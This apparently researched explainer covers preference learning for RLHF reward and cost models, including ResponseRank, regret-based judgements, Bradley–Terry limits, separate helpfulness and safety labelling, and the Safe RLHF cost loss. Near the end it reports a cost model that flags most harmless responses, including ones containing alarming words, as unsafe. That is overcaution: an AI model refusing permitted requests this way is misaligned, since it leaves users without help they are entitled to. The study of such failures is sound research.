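Annotators usually judge each pair in a large language model dataset only once, so the reward model can't estimate the difference in reward between two responses from the share of votes each received. It has to infer the difference from choices in similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signal of how strong each preference was, such as how quickly the annotator answered or how many annotators agreed.

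Raw signals of preference strength, such as response time, are hard to compare because some people click faster than others. ResponseRank therefore sorts comparisons only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order. If someone took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the method treats the first preference as stronger but doesn't estimate by how much.

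The reward model then learns to reproduce this order. Let s₁ and s₂ be the score differences it predicts for the two pairs, each counted as positive if the model agrees with the annotator's choice. The method adds an anchor with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom of the ranking and maximises

P = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

The first factor is the probability that pair 1 ranks highest, and the second is the probability that pair 2 ranks above the anchor. With differences of 2 and 1, P is 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the model swaps the two differences, P is 0.22 and the loss is 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases, because the model predicts both choices correctly either way. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

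On artificial data with simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the comparisons to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of them. The test with human annotators used MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' judgments of language model responses, with four annotations per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with three different signals and tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

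| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better than Bradley–Terry; about 30% fewer pairs needed to match it |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor; not a useful signal in this dataset |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications, which obscures how long the choice itself took. The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, not the number of answers. A developer who doesn't already have several annotations per pair would have to pay for them, and four answers on each of 70 pairs cost more than one answer on each of 100.

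A more basic limitation is that agreement and response time don't measure how much a difference matters. Agreement measures consistency directly, so it helps a model learn the Bradley–Terry differences from less data, but people agree about a typo even if it matters little. They also spot it quickly, so response time has the same weakness. Of the three signals, only the annotator's own label could express that a hard-to-spot difference matters a lot, and it brought no clear gain. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried the method on four simulated control tasks, using the true difference in reward as the signal. The policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method improves a language model's policy.

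### Summed reward or regret

So far, a clip's score has been the sum of the rewards earned during the clip. This is an assumption about people, namely that they add up what they see and ignore where the clip started and where it leads. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how well the robot acted given its situation. They measure this by regret, which in an environment without chance is

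regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given situation. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available and positive otherwise. The probability of choosing a clip is again a logistic function, now of the difference in regret between the two clips, and the clip with less regret is more likely to be chosen.

The two accounts can predict opposite choices, as in their example of a car and a brick wall. In clip A, a car with plenty of room speeds towards the wall until it can no longer stop, and the clip ends just before the crash. In clip B, a car that was about to crash swerves and is only scraped. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 4 (the numbers are invented).

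| | V(start) | Reward during clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A: heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Clip B: escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If people judge clips by summed reward, they will choose clip A with a probability of 0.73, because nothing bad has happened in it yet. If they judge by regret, they will choose clip B with a probability of 0.98. A fitting procedure that assumes summed rewards when people choose B will assign a higher reward to scraping along a wall than to driving towards one. SP3O's assumption lies between the two, because it includes the value of the clip's final state but doesn't subtract the value of its starting state.

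When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret by the decision rather than its outcome. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high summed reward, but buying a ticket loses money on average, so the clip has positive regret. Judging clips by regret therefore requires annotators to recognise good decisions, which is less realistic the less they know about the task.

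In theory, regret-based comparisons are also more informative. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of them determines which policies are best. A clip has zero regret exactly when it contains only best actions, so the top-ranked clips show what to do in every situation. If adding a constant to the reward at each step makes wandering the best plan, finishing now carries regret, so the predicted choices change and the constant can be detected.

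Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by recruiting crowdworkers for a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and smaller amounts depend on the road. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret formula predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, summed reward with 0.62, and guessing with 0.69. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people made. Regret fits better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

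With small training sets, the regret method's learned rewards also led to near-optimal policies more often than the other method's. Both methods always produced near-optimal policies when the training sets were larger.

These participants had learned what every event was worth in dollars and had played the game themselves, aiming to maximise the final outcome. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari annotators nearly opposite instructions, telling them not to worry about how the player had got into its situation and to treat a clip that began after the player's death as average play. The study by Knox and colleagues therefore shows that people who understand a whole task lean towards regret, but not that every annotator does. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and interface design can push people towards either kind of judgement.

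### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Standard software fits a sum of per-step scores however people judge. Regret is also a sum over steps, adding up how far each action falls short of the best one available. The negative of this shortfall is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and below 0 for all others. If annotators judge by regret, the fitted scores therefore estimate the optimal advantage, but training treats them as rewards.

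Knox and colleagues (2023) show that mistaking an advantage function for a reward function is less harmful than it sounds. With an exact advantage function, the best action always has a reward of 0 and every other action has a lower one. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and the policies that reach it are the ones that are best under the true reward. Learning also becomes easier, because the penalty for a bad action arrives immediately instead of many steps later. In simulated grid tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the summed-reward method works well in practice although it describes people poorly.

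An estimated advantage function, however, still has a free constant, because the comparisons don't force the best action's score to be exactly 0. If the score is slightly positive along some circular route, a robot that uses the estimate as its reward can keep collecting reward by going round forever. If every circular route loses reward, the robot will try to end the attempt, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 small experiments, Knox and colleagues compared policies trained on this reward with policies that simply take the action with the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the total reward on the best circular route correctly predicted which policy did better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of an attempt brought the best actions' scores closer to 0, but not all the way. A program that followed the regret formula generated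 all the preferences in these experiments.

The same reasoning applies to chatbot training, which usually treats each reply as an isolated decision even though it affects the rest of the conversation. If annotators judge by regret, the score of a reply already includes its effect on what follows, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The code would be the same whether the scores are interpreted as rewards or advantages. The interpretation would matter to a developer who wanted to add up scores over several turns, because a sum of advantages isn't a sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues did not test whether people judge chatbot replies by regret.

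### When no single score fits

Both accounts still assume that each item has a score that explains people's choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop this assumption and start from the data, which give the probability that one response beats another for each prompt and pair of responses. They prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities only if each response can be assigned one positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two responses' numbers.

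For a set of scores to fit the comparisons, the odds must multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A has to beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. Raheja and Pochhi cite cyclical preferences and differences between annotators as reasons real data break this rule.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees that Bradley–Terry fits. For each prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two different sources. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing one. A developer can meet this condition by generating "good" and "bad" responses with two separate models. Making each good response by editing a bad one breaks the independence, which Pukdee and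 colleagues treat as a warning sign that Bradley–Terry may not suit the data, though dependent data can still happen to have preference probabilities that scores can reproduce.

Training produces scores even when no scores can match the true preference probabilities exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. These scores are a compromise between the pairs, so changing the mix of pairs can change them. The table shows this for the three responses above.

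| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Fitted, all pairs equally common | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Fitted, A–C pairs ten times as common | 56% | 56% | 62% |

The two fits involve the same people with the same preferences and differ only in the choice of pairs, which halves the score difference between A and C. A developer who changes how pairs are selected may therefore also change the reward, even if every label is correct.

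Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items. They took preferences that fitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly and distorted them in a way that should leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. With about 131,000 comparisons, the scores fitted to the original and distorted preferences came close to the same target. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 points for the distorted ones. When preferences don't fit the model, more data improves the estimate of the best-fitting scores but cannot remove the gap between the preferences those scores predict and people's actual preferences.

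The pairs also need to link the responses to one another. If annotators compare A only with B and C only with D, adding the same constant to the scores of A and B does not change the predicted preference for either pair, so the ranking of A against C is arbitrary. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as a measure of how well the compared pairs determine the score differences that matter in later use. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the size of the score differences, because a small error can reverse the ranking of responses with close scores.

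They calculated both for four public datasets. For each, they fitted a simple reward model to 10,000 pairs and tested it on general requests from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety comparisons, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute the two datasets' low accuracy to this mismatch with the test. SHP did better despite its smaller margins. PKU-SafeRLHF has much lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but was slightly more accurate, so connectivity doesn't fully explain the results. The test's correct answers also came from another reward model rather than people, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model.

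## Deciding what to ask: one overall preference, or helpfulness and safety apart

Fitted scores depend on which responses annotators compare and on the criterion the developer gives them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help planning a serious violent crime. Response A refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while response B is a complete, well-organised answer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Safe RLHF* to show that the more helpful response can be the more harmful one.

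When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, an annotator who has to pick the better one overall must decide which quality matters more. If 60% of annotators go by safety and 40% by helpfulness, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the safer response a reward only 0.41 higher, however harmful the other response is. The developer can't work out from this difference how helpful or harmful either response was.

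Developers can collect the judgements in four main ways:

| Design | What it requires | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | One answer per pair, and guidance on weighing conflicting aims | Tasks where help and harm rarely conflict, or where annotators are supposed to make the trade-off |
| Separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm | Two answers per pair, usually a safety label for each response, and trained annotators | Chatbots, where both qualities need human judgement and often conflict |
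| Safety judgements only | A task reward that a program can calculate | Robots with a simple goal and dangers that are hard to write down |
| Overall preferences, with safety inferred afterwards | Comparisons grouped by annotator, and annotators who agree about safety | Existing data that nobody labelled for safety |

### A safety label, then two rankings

Researchers at Peking University built the main public datasets that compare helpfulness and safety separately. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) created the earliest, *BeaverTails*, by having the language model Alpaca-7B respond to questions written to provoke harmful answers. Annotators then worked in two stages.

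In the first stage, an annotator checks one question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. Because annotators judge the question and answer together, a pair can be safe even when the question is harmful. For example, if a user makes an antisemitic claim, the answer "I agree!" is unsafe, but a rebuttal can make the pair safe.

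In the second stage, annotators see several responses to the same prompt, with their safety labels, and rank them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they must ignore law, morality and correctness and consider only whether the response gives the user what they wanted, so a more workable crime plan ranks higher. For harmlessness, they must rank every safe response above every unsafe one. Annotators who think a label is wrong can flag it for the researchers to check.

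A ranking yields several comparisons. Ranking six responses, for example, gives 15 pairs. Dai and colleagues, who used the same scheme, collected three to six responses per prompt.

The helpfulness and harmlessness criteria partly overlap. Under the harmlessness instructions, a safe response that offers advice, facts and legal grounds ranks above a bare refusal. This discourages a policy from refusing everything, but it also means the harm ranking partly measures helpfulness.

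Correctness hardly counts in either ranking. Under the instructions, a factual error counts as harmful only if it bears on personal safety, law or morality. In one of their examples, an answer that describes the events of 6 January 2021 as a Ukrainian election is still rated safe, whereas an answer that wrongly reassures the user about eating 4,000 mg of salt is rated unsafe. A detailed false answer can therefore do well on both rankings, so a developer who wants truthful answers to ordinary questions would have to collect further judgements.

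The researchers divided the annotation into stages after a single-pass method failed. Annotators had judged safety and ranked the responses in the same pass, and the researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks. The researchers and annotators disagreed about how far an incorrect answer counts as harmful, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. Much of the ranking data was unusable because it depended on safety labels that were wrong.

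Ji and colleagues then replaced the broad safety judgement with the 14 narrower ones, and report that annotators' agreement with the researchers rose by about 15% in quality checks. Over two months, it rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The annotators were also gaining practice, and their supervisors discussed open questions with the researchers almost daily, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement.

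A yes-or-no safety label still treats an insult the same as instructions for building a bomb. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) therefore added three levels of severity and expanded the list of harm categories to 19. Minor harm is brief and passes without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention. Severe harm is lasting and often affects whole groups.

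Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that take images as well as text in *Safe RLHF-V*. They found direct safety labels too inconsistent to use because annotators paid attention to different parts of an image, so they scored safety from −3 to 3 instead. Negative scores mean the response is harmful, with lower scores for greater harm. Scores of 0 and 1 are for plain refusals, and 2 and 3 are for responses that also warn or advise the user. The scale still separates safe from unsafe responses, so a cost model can use that boundary to set its zero point.

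### Does separating the questions give better labels?

Dai and colleagues compared the two designs on responses from their first round of training. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, and also gave a single overall preference.

| Criterion | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% |
| Safety | 66.53% |
| Overall preference | 61.65% |

Two people guessing at random would agree half the time, so the gain of five to seven percentage points is considerable. The researchers also checked a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and below 80% of the overall preferences.

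The approval figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Under the contract with the annotation company, the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. An approval rate may therefore be at least 90% partly because they rejected worse batches.

The agreement figures come from unusually well-prepared annotators. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that crowdworkers may struggle to understand artificially separated criteria. They wrote two guides, one on the categories of harm and one on the difference between the rankings. Candidates also had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on an entry test, and only 70 out of about 200 passed. A developer who asked untrained crowdworkers the same two questions might see no improvement in agreement. A single question with a precise rule for weighing help against harm might also have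 produced more agreement than the overall preference did here.

The larger BeaverTails dataset gives reason to doubt that ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately improves agreement. It contains 99,734 different question-answer pairs, each labelled by 3.34 people on average. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels, but only on 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. The last two figures are close to the 61.65% for an overall preference in *Safe RLHF*. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the responses differ between the datasets, but it shows that separate rankings can produce as much disagreement as a combined one. The rule that safe responses rank above unsafe ones should have raised agreement on harmlessness, since it settles the order whenever annotators agree that one response is safe and the other is not.

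The yes-or-no label was the most consistent of these judgements. Some of the benefit of the two-stage scheme may therefore come from giving annotators a checklist rather than from separating helpfulness from harm.

The final test of either kind of label is how well a policy trained on it behaves. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, annotators judged the same question-answer pairs both by overall preference and by helpfulness and safety separately, and Ji and colleagues trained three small Alpaca models on each kind of label. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won against its own starting point.

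| Model | Helpfulness: overall preference | Helpfulness: separate | Harmlessness: overall preference | Harmlessness: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, although the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca1 was negligible. But the training algorithm also differed. The models with overall preferences were trained with ordinary RLHF, while the others were trained with a reward model, a cost model and a constraint. The results therefore support using separate labels and constrained training together, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the labels alone.

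### Who makes the trade-off

Higher agreement shows that a question is easier to answer consistently, not that the answers better reflect what people want. Annotators would agree almost perfectly, for example, on which of two responses is longer. Disagreement about overall preferences may come partly from carelessness or confusion, which a clearer question removes, and partly from real differences of opinion about how much risk is acceptable for a useful answer. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately doesn't resolve those differences, because annotators no longer have to say how they would weigh one against the other.

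Somebody still has to decide. Suppose the fitted models score three responses to a question about medication as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −3 |
| General information with a warning | 2 | −1 |
| Exact doses | 3 | +1 |

If the cost limit for each response is 0, the general information is best. A limit of −2 allows only the refusal, and a limit of +2 makes the exact doses best. The labels are compatible with all three choices, since no annotator said how much risk a given amount of help would justify.

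*Safe RLHF* set the limit on average cost at 0 for the first round of training and at −3 for the next two. The researchers had already made a related choice in the annotation guide, which defines what counts as unsafe and therefore where zero lies on the cost scale.

With separate labels for helpfulness and safety, a developer can publish the safety limit, defend it and change it without asking annotators again. With overall preferences, the trade-off is spread over thousands of individual answers, and changing it means collecting new ones. But separate labels leave the decision to whoever sets the limit. Annotators who understand a particular case well, such as a nurse who knows why a colleague might need exact doses, can't say how helpfulness and safety should be weighed in that case.

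### When the task reward is already known

When a program can already score how well a robot does its task, annotators need to judge only safety. They have no helpfulness question to confuse with the safety one, and they don't need to know how well the robot is performing.

The difficulty is the amount of labelling. According to *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), earlier methods needed feedback on individual states, which takes a lot of work to collect. Its method uses judgements of longer stretches of behaviour, gathered between rounds of training from a person or an automatic system. As with comparisons of clips, one label for a whole run doesn't identify the step responsible, so the method treats the problem as classifying single states with noisy labels. It also selects which runs to show, because there are too many to review. In several simulated domains, the resulting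 policies came close to those trained with the true cost function. *TraCeS* (2025) also tries to identify the time steps responsible when people label only whole runs.

Developers could use this design to train language models on tasks with checkable rewards, such as writing code that has to pass tests. People would then judge only whether the code is dangerous.

### Inferring safety from undivided preferences

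Many existing datasets contain only overall preferences. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract safety from them afterwards. They assume that annotators have different goals but avoid the same dangers, so that each annotator's reward is

r = r_user + r_share.

Suppose each annotator's reward is the sum of a personal term, which differs between annotators, and a safety term, which is −K for an action that is unsafe in the current state and 0 otherwise. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one. For runs of 10 steps with a personal reward between −1 and 1 per step, two runs can differ by at most 20 in personal reward, so any K above 20 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons of this kind also ranks every safe run above every unsafe one.

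Adding that reward model to the reward for a new task is still risky, because the model has learned the annotators' goals along with their shared caution. If most of them wanted a robot to run slowly, the robot will do worse on a new task that calls for speed. Lin and Brown show that, with 10 possible runs, if one group supplies more than 90% of the comparisons, the learned ranking will be identical to that group's.

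An alternative is to combine behaviours instead of rewards. An encoder takes a set of comparisons from one annotator and infers a code for that annotator's unstated goals. A low-level policy then learns the behaviour that fits each code. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses among these behaviours step by step to maximise only the task reward. If every available behaviour avoids the shared dangers, the combination should avoid them too.

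Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated environments with artificial preferences. The table scales reward so that 1 is the reward achieved by a method given the true safety penalty, and scales cost so that 1 is the cost incurred by a policy trained only on the task reward.

| Training signal | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a model of mixed preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
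| Combined behaviours from mixed preferences (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward plus a model of safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Inferring safety from mixed preferences removed nearly all the violations, but asking about safety directly did slightly better on both measures. Inferring it therefore makes most sense when the preferences have already been collected. When one goal supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, average performance fell by less than 0.02 with combined behaviours and by at least 0.1 with added rewards. Randomly reversing some of the preferences made the policies less safe.

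The language test was very simple, since the policy only had to choose between two ready-made responses. One simulated user supplied 80% of the preferences and another supplied 20%. Training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a cost of 0.24. The combined behaviours avoided every harmful choice, for a cost of 0.00, but their reward was only 0.75.

In all these experiments, the program that generated the preferences had a shared view of safety built in. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real crowds may not have one. For example, the BeaverTails annotators agreed slightly less often about which response was more harmless than about which was more helpful, and they first disagreed with the researchers about what counts as harmless.

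## Fitting a cost function to safety judgements

Reward and cost functions can be learned from the same kind of comparison, but the average cost also has to stay within a limit. Whether the average meets that limit depends on where zero lies on the cost scale and how large each cost is.

The three answers to the medication question show what happens when the cost function's zero point is not fixed. Suppose a policy gives each answer equally often.

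| Response | First cost function | Second cost function |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −3 | −1 |
| General information with a warning | −1 | +1 |
| Exact doses | +1 | +3 |
| Average | −1 | +1 |

Both functions predict the same answers for every pair because they give the same cost differences. But with a limit of 0, the policy passes under the first function and fails under the second, which also treats the general information as unsafe.

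Safety labels fix the zero point of the cost function but not the size of the costs. Suppose the average cost must not exceed zero, and nine responses in ten are safe with a cost of −1, while the tenth is unsafe. If the unsafe response has a cost of +3, the average is −0.6 and the policy passes. If its cost is +12, the average is +0.3 and the policy fails. Both cost functions rank the responses in the same order and put them on the correct side of zero. They differ only in the predicted rate at which annotators rank a safe and an unsafe response the wrong way round, which is about once in 56 comparisons for the first and once in 440,000 for the second. A developer with a few dozen comparisons of such a pair, all ranked correctly, has little evidence for choosing between the two.

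### The loss used in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues fit the cost model to harm rankings and safety labels together. For a pair of responses, let C_h be the cost of the one that the annotator ranked as more harmful and C_l the cost of the other. Each response also has a sign s, which is +1 if the annotator labelled it unsafe and −1 if the label was "safe". With σ for the logistic function, the loss for the pair is

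loss = −ln σ(C_h − C_l) − ln σ(s_h × C_h) − ln σ(s_l × C_l).

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, except that the "winner" is the more harmful response. The other two terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons, but against a hypothetical response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. The probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than this borderline one is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). An "unsafe" label therefore counts as a judgement that the response is more harmful than the borderline one, and a "safe" label as a judgement that it is less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline response, because only its cost enters the formula.

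Suppose the cost model currently assigns a cost of +1.5 to the exact doses and −0.5 to the general information, and the annotator has labelled the first unsafe and the second safe. The table shows the loss for this pair, and the loss if both costs were 1 higher.

| Term | Costs +1.5 and −0.5 | Costs +2.5 and +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| "Unsafe" label on the exact doses | 0.201 | 0.079 |
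| "Safe" label on the general information | 0.474 | 0.974 |
| Total | 0.802 | 1.180 |

The shift leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the total loss through the label terms, because the cost of the general information is now on the wrong side of zero. Before the shift, the loss pushes the cost of the exact doses up with a strength of 0.30 (0.12 from the comparison and 0.18 from the label) and the cost of the general information down with a strength of 0.50 (0.12 from the comparison and 0.38 from the label). Since every response has a label, the labels anchor the costs separately for each prompt.

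The label terms also make the costs interpretable. With these terms alone, a response that 88% of annotators would call unsafe gets a cost of 2, and one that 99% would call unsafe gets a cost of 4.6. Like learned rewards, these costs measure how consistently people judge a response, not how much damage it would do. The harm rankings help somewhat, since an annotator who sees both responses can rank a dangerous dose as more harmful than an insult, but each ranking covers only responses to one prompt.

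Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of their three rounds and tested it on annotations it had not seen.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One model for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful response identified | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Safe or unsafe identified | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

Accuracy on safety labels fell by about eleven points after the first round. From the second round on, researchers added prompts they had written to draw unsafe responses from the current policy. The policy had also become safer, so its remaining failures were probably less blatant. If so, the cost model was least reliable on the borderline responses that matter most for a cost limit of zero. The model was less accurate at ranking responses, which is a harder task than labelling them. The labels already give the order when one response is safe and the other is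 not, so the difficult pairs are those where both are safe or both are unsafe.

Dai and colleagues tried dropping the rankings and training a policy with a plain safety classifier's raw output (the number it computes before turning it into a probability) as the cost. Harmlessness improved much less than with the combined loss. Their explanation is that the policy learns from the rankings which direction to improve in, and from the labels when it has improved enough. Without the labels, the cost would have no usable zero, and the developer would be back to subtracting it from the reward with a fixed weight.

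### Do comparisons push safe responses above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this combined loss has a structural flaw. An annotator comparing two harmless responses must still mark one as more harmful, which pushes that response's cost up, while its "safe" label pushes the cost down. But k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and only k labels, so five responses give ten comparisons but only five labels, and the imbalance grows with each added response. Eventually, they say, the comparisons outweigh the labels, and a response that everyone considers safe gets a positive cost.

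Their proof uses a small example in which response A is very safe and its cost stays at −0.9. Response B is also safe, but annotators always rank it as more harmful than A. With N such comparisons and K "safe" labels, the comparisons push B's cost, C_B, up with a strength of N × σ(−0.9 − C_B), and the labels push it down with a strength of K × σ(C_B). At a cost of +0.1, these strengths are 0.269N and 0.525K, which balance when N is 1.95 times K. Five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, a slightly higher ratio, so B's cost settles just above +0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

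The counter-example's arithmetic is right, but its counts do not match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss averages over pairs and includes both responses' labels in each pair, so a response's label is counted once for every pair that contains it. Five responses give ten comparisons and twenty label terms, with each response taking part in four comparisons and having its label counted four times. The counter-example instead gives B ten comparisons and five labels. With equal numbers of each, and with A still fixed at −0.9, the two pressures on B's cost balance where σ(C_B) equals σ(−0.9 − C_B). This gives B a cost of −0.45, which is halfway between A's cost and zero and well below zero.

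The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Take k safe responses to one prompt, let the model score each of them freely, and let c be the highest of the costs. At a point where the forces on that response balance,

(k − 1) × σ(c) = Σ σ(c_other − c),

with the sum running over the other k − 1 responses. All the other costs are lower than c, so every term in the sum is below one half and the whole sum is below (k − 1)/2. Then σ(c) is below one half as well, which means that c is negative. Should c start out at zero or above, the labels push it down with a strength of at least (k − 1)/2 and the comparisons cannot match that. Adding responses makes no difference, because labels and comparisons multiply together. Nor do unsafe responses to the same prompt, since annotators must rank them as more harmful than any safe one, and those comparisons push the safe response further down.

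If a developer counted each label only once, with five responses and the other four costs fixed at −0.9, the worst safe response would settle at about +0.7, and the objection would have some force. But the other four costs would have to stay where they are. Comparisons depend only on differences, so all five costs can move down together without changing the comparison loss, and the loss on the five "safe" labels falls as they do. Something else, such as a penalty on large scores, would have to hold the costs up. The objection therefore applies to a version of the loss that counts labels once per response and has costs that can't move freely. A developer who writes such a version should take the objection seriously, but it doesn't apply to the published loss.

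This argument is limited because a real cost model is one network for all prompts, so it can't score each response independently. If a safe response resembles many unsafe ones, the network may well give it a positive cost, and it does misclassify some responses, with error rates of 4% to 15% on safety labels. But these are ordinary generalisation errors, and there is no reason for them to grow with the number of responses per prompt.

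A second calculation by Pandit and colleagues is even less persuasive. They take a safe response with a cost of −0.92 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.61, as a good cost model should produce, and calculate a loss of 12.2. But they subtract the costs in the wrong order. Dai and colleagues subtract the less harmful response's cost from the more harmful one's. This example does the reverse, so the comparison term raises the loss when the model ranks the pair correctly. With the costs in the published order, the loss is 0.44.

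### Keyword sensitivity

A cost model may flag safe responses because it reacts to alarming words instead of to what a response means, as Pandit and colleagues report for the Safe RLHF cost model. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response is that it can't be done without a lockpick and that one should call a locksmith or wait. In another, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the response is a refusal on the grounds that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". The cost model flagged both responses, although human experts considered them safe.

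Pandit and colleagues had a Safe RLHF policy respond to 1,000 of their own test prompts. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 of the responses as safe, and experts agreed with 86 of these classifications. A rival cost model classified 786 as safe, and experts agreed with 714. The Safe RLHF model therefore rejected at least 628 responses that experts considered safe. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words, the Safe RLHF model accepted the policy's responses to 18 of 250 harmless prompts, while humans accepted 221.

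They also tested it on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, using the original annotators' labels. The cost model correctly classified all 534 unsafe responses but only 44 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues report 84% to 96% on the same kind of data. All its errors were safe responses marked unsafe, as if the model's zero were in the wrong place. The cause could be a fault in the model or a difference in how the test ran it, such as the prompt format or cut-off.

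Such a misplaced zero would also weaken the case that the model relies on keywords. If the model rejects nearly everything, it will reject nearly every response that contains the word "dangerous", and also most that don't. A more specific test would compare scores within pairs of responses that have the same meaning, where only one contains the alarming word. Pandit and colleagues add that the model can miss harmful responses that avoid the usual words, which is plausible, although the cost model missed none of the 534 unsafe responses in the test on the Safe RLHF data.

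### A classifier as the cost model

The alternative cost model is a safety classifier. Pandit and colleagues retrained the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons between responses. The classifier outputs the estimated probability that a response is unsafe, and it is trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions.

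A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the roughly 3,680 pairs. Many of these were harmless responses full of alarming words, included so that the model would have to learn to distinguish alarming language from actual harm. The rest came from other language models, attack prompts and the Safe RLHF data. Any response with information that could help someone do harm was labelled unsafe, whatever the user's stated reason for asking.

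When Pandit and colleagues trained this classifier on the Safe RLHF training data instead, it recognised 444 of the 466 safe responses and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones, or 97% overall. They also swapped it into Safe RLHF training without changing how the limit was enforced. The share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share judged both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. Changing the enforcement method as well brought further gains. The prompts came from the same curated collection as the classifier's training data, which gives the classifier an advantage.

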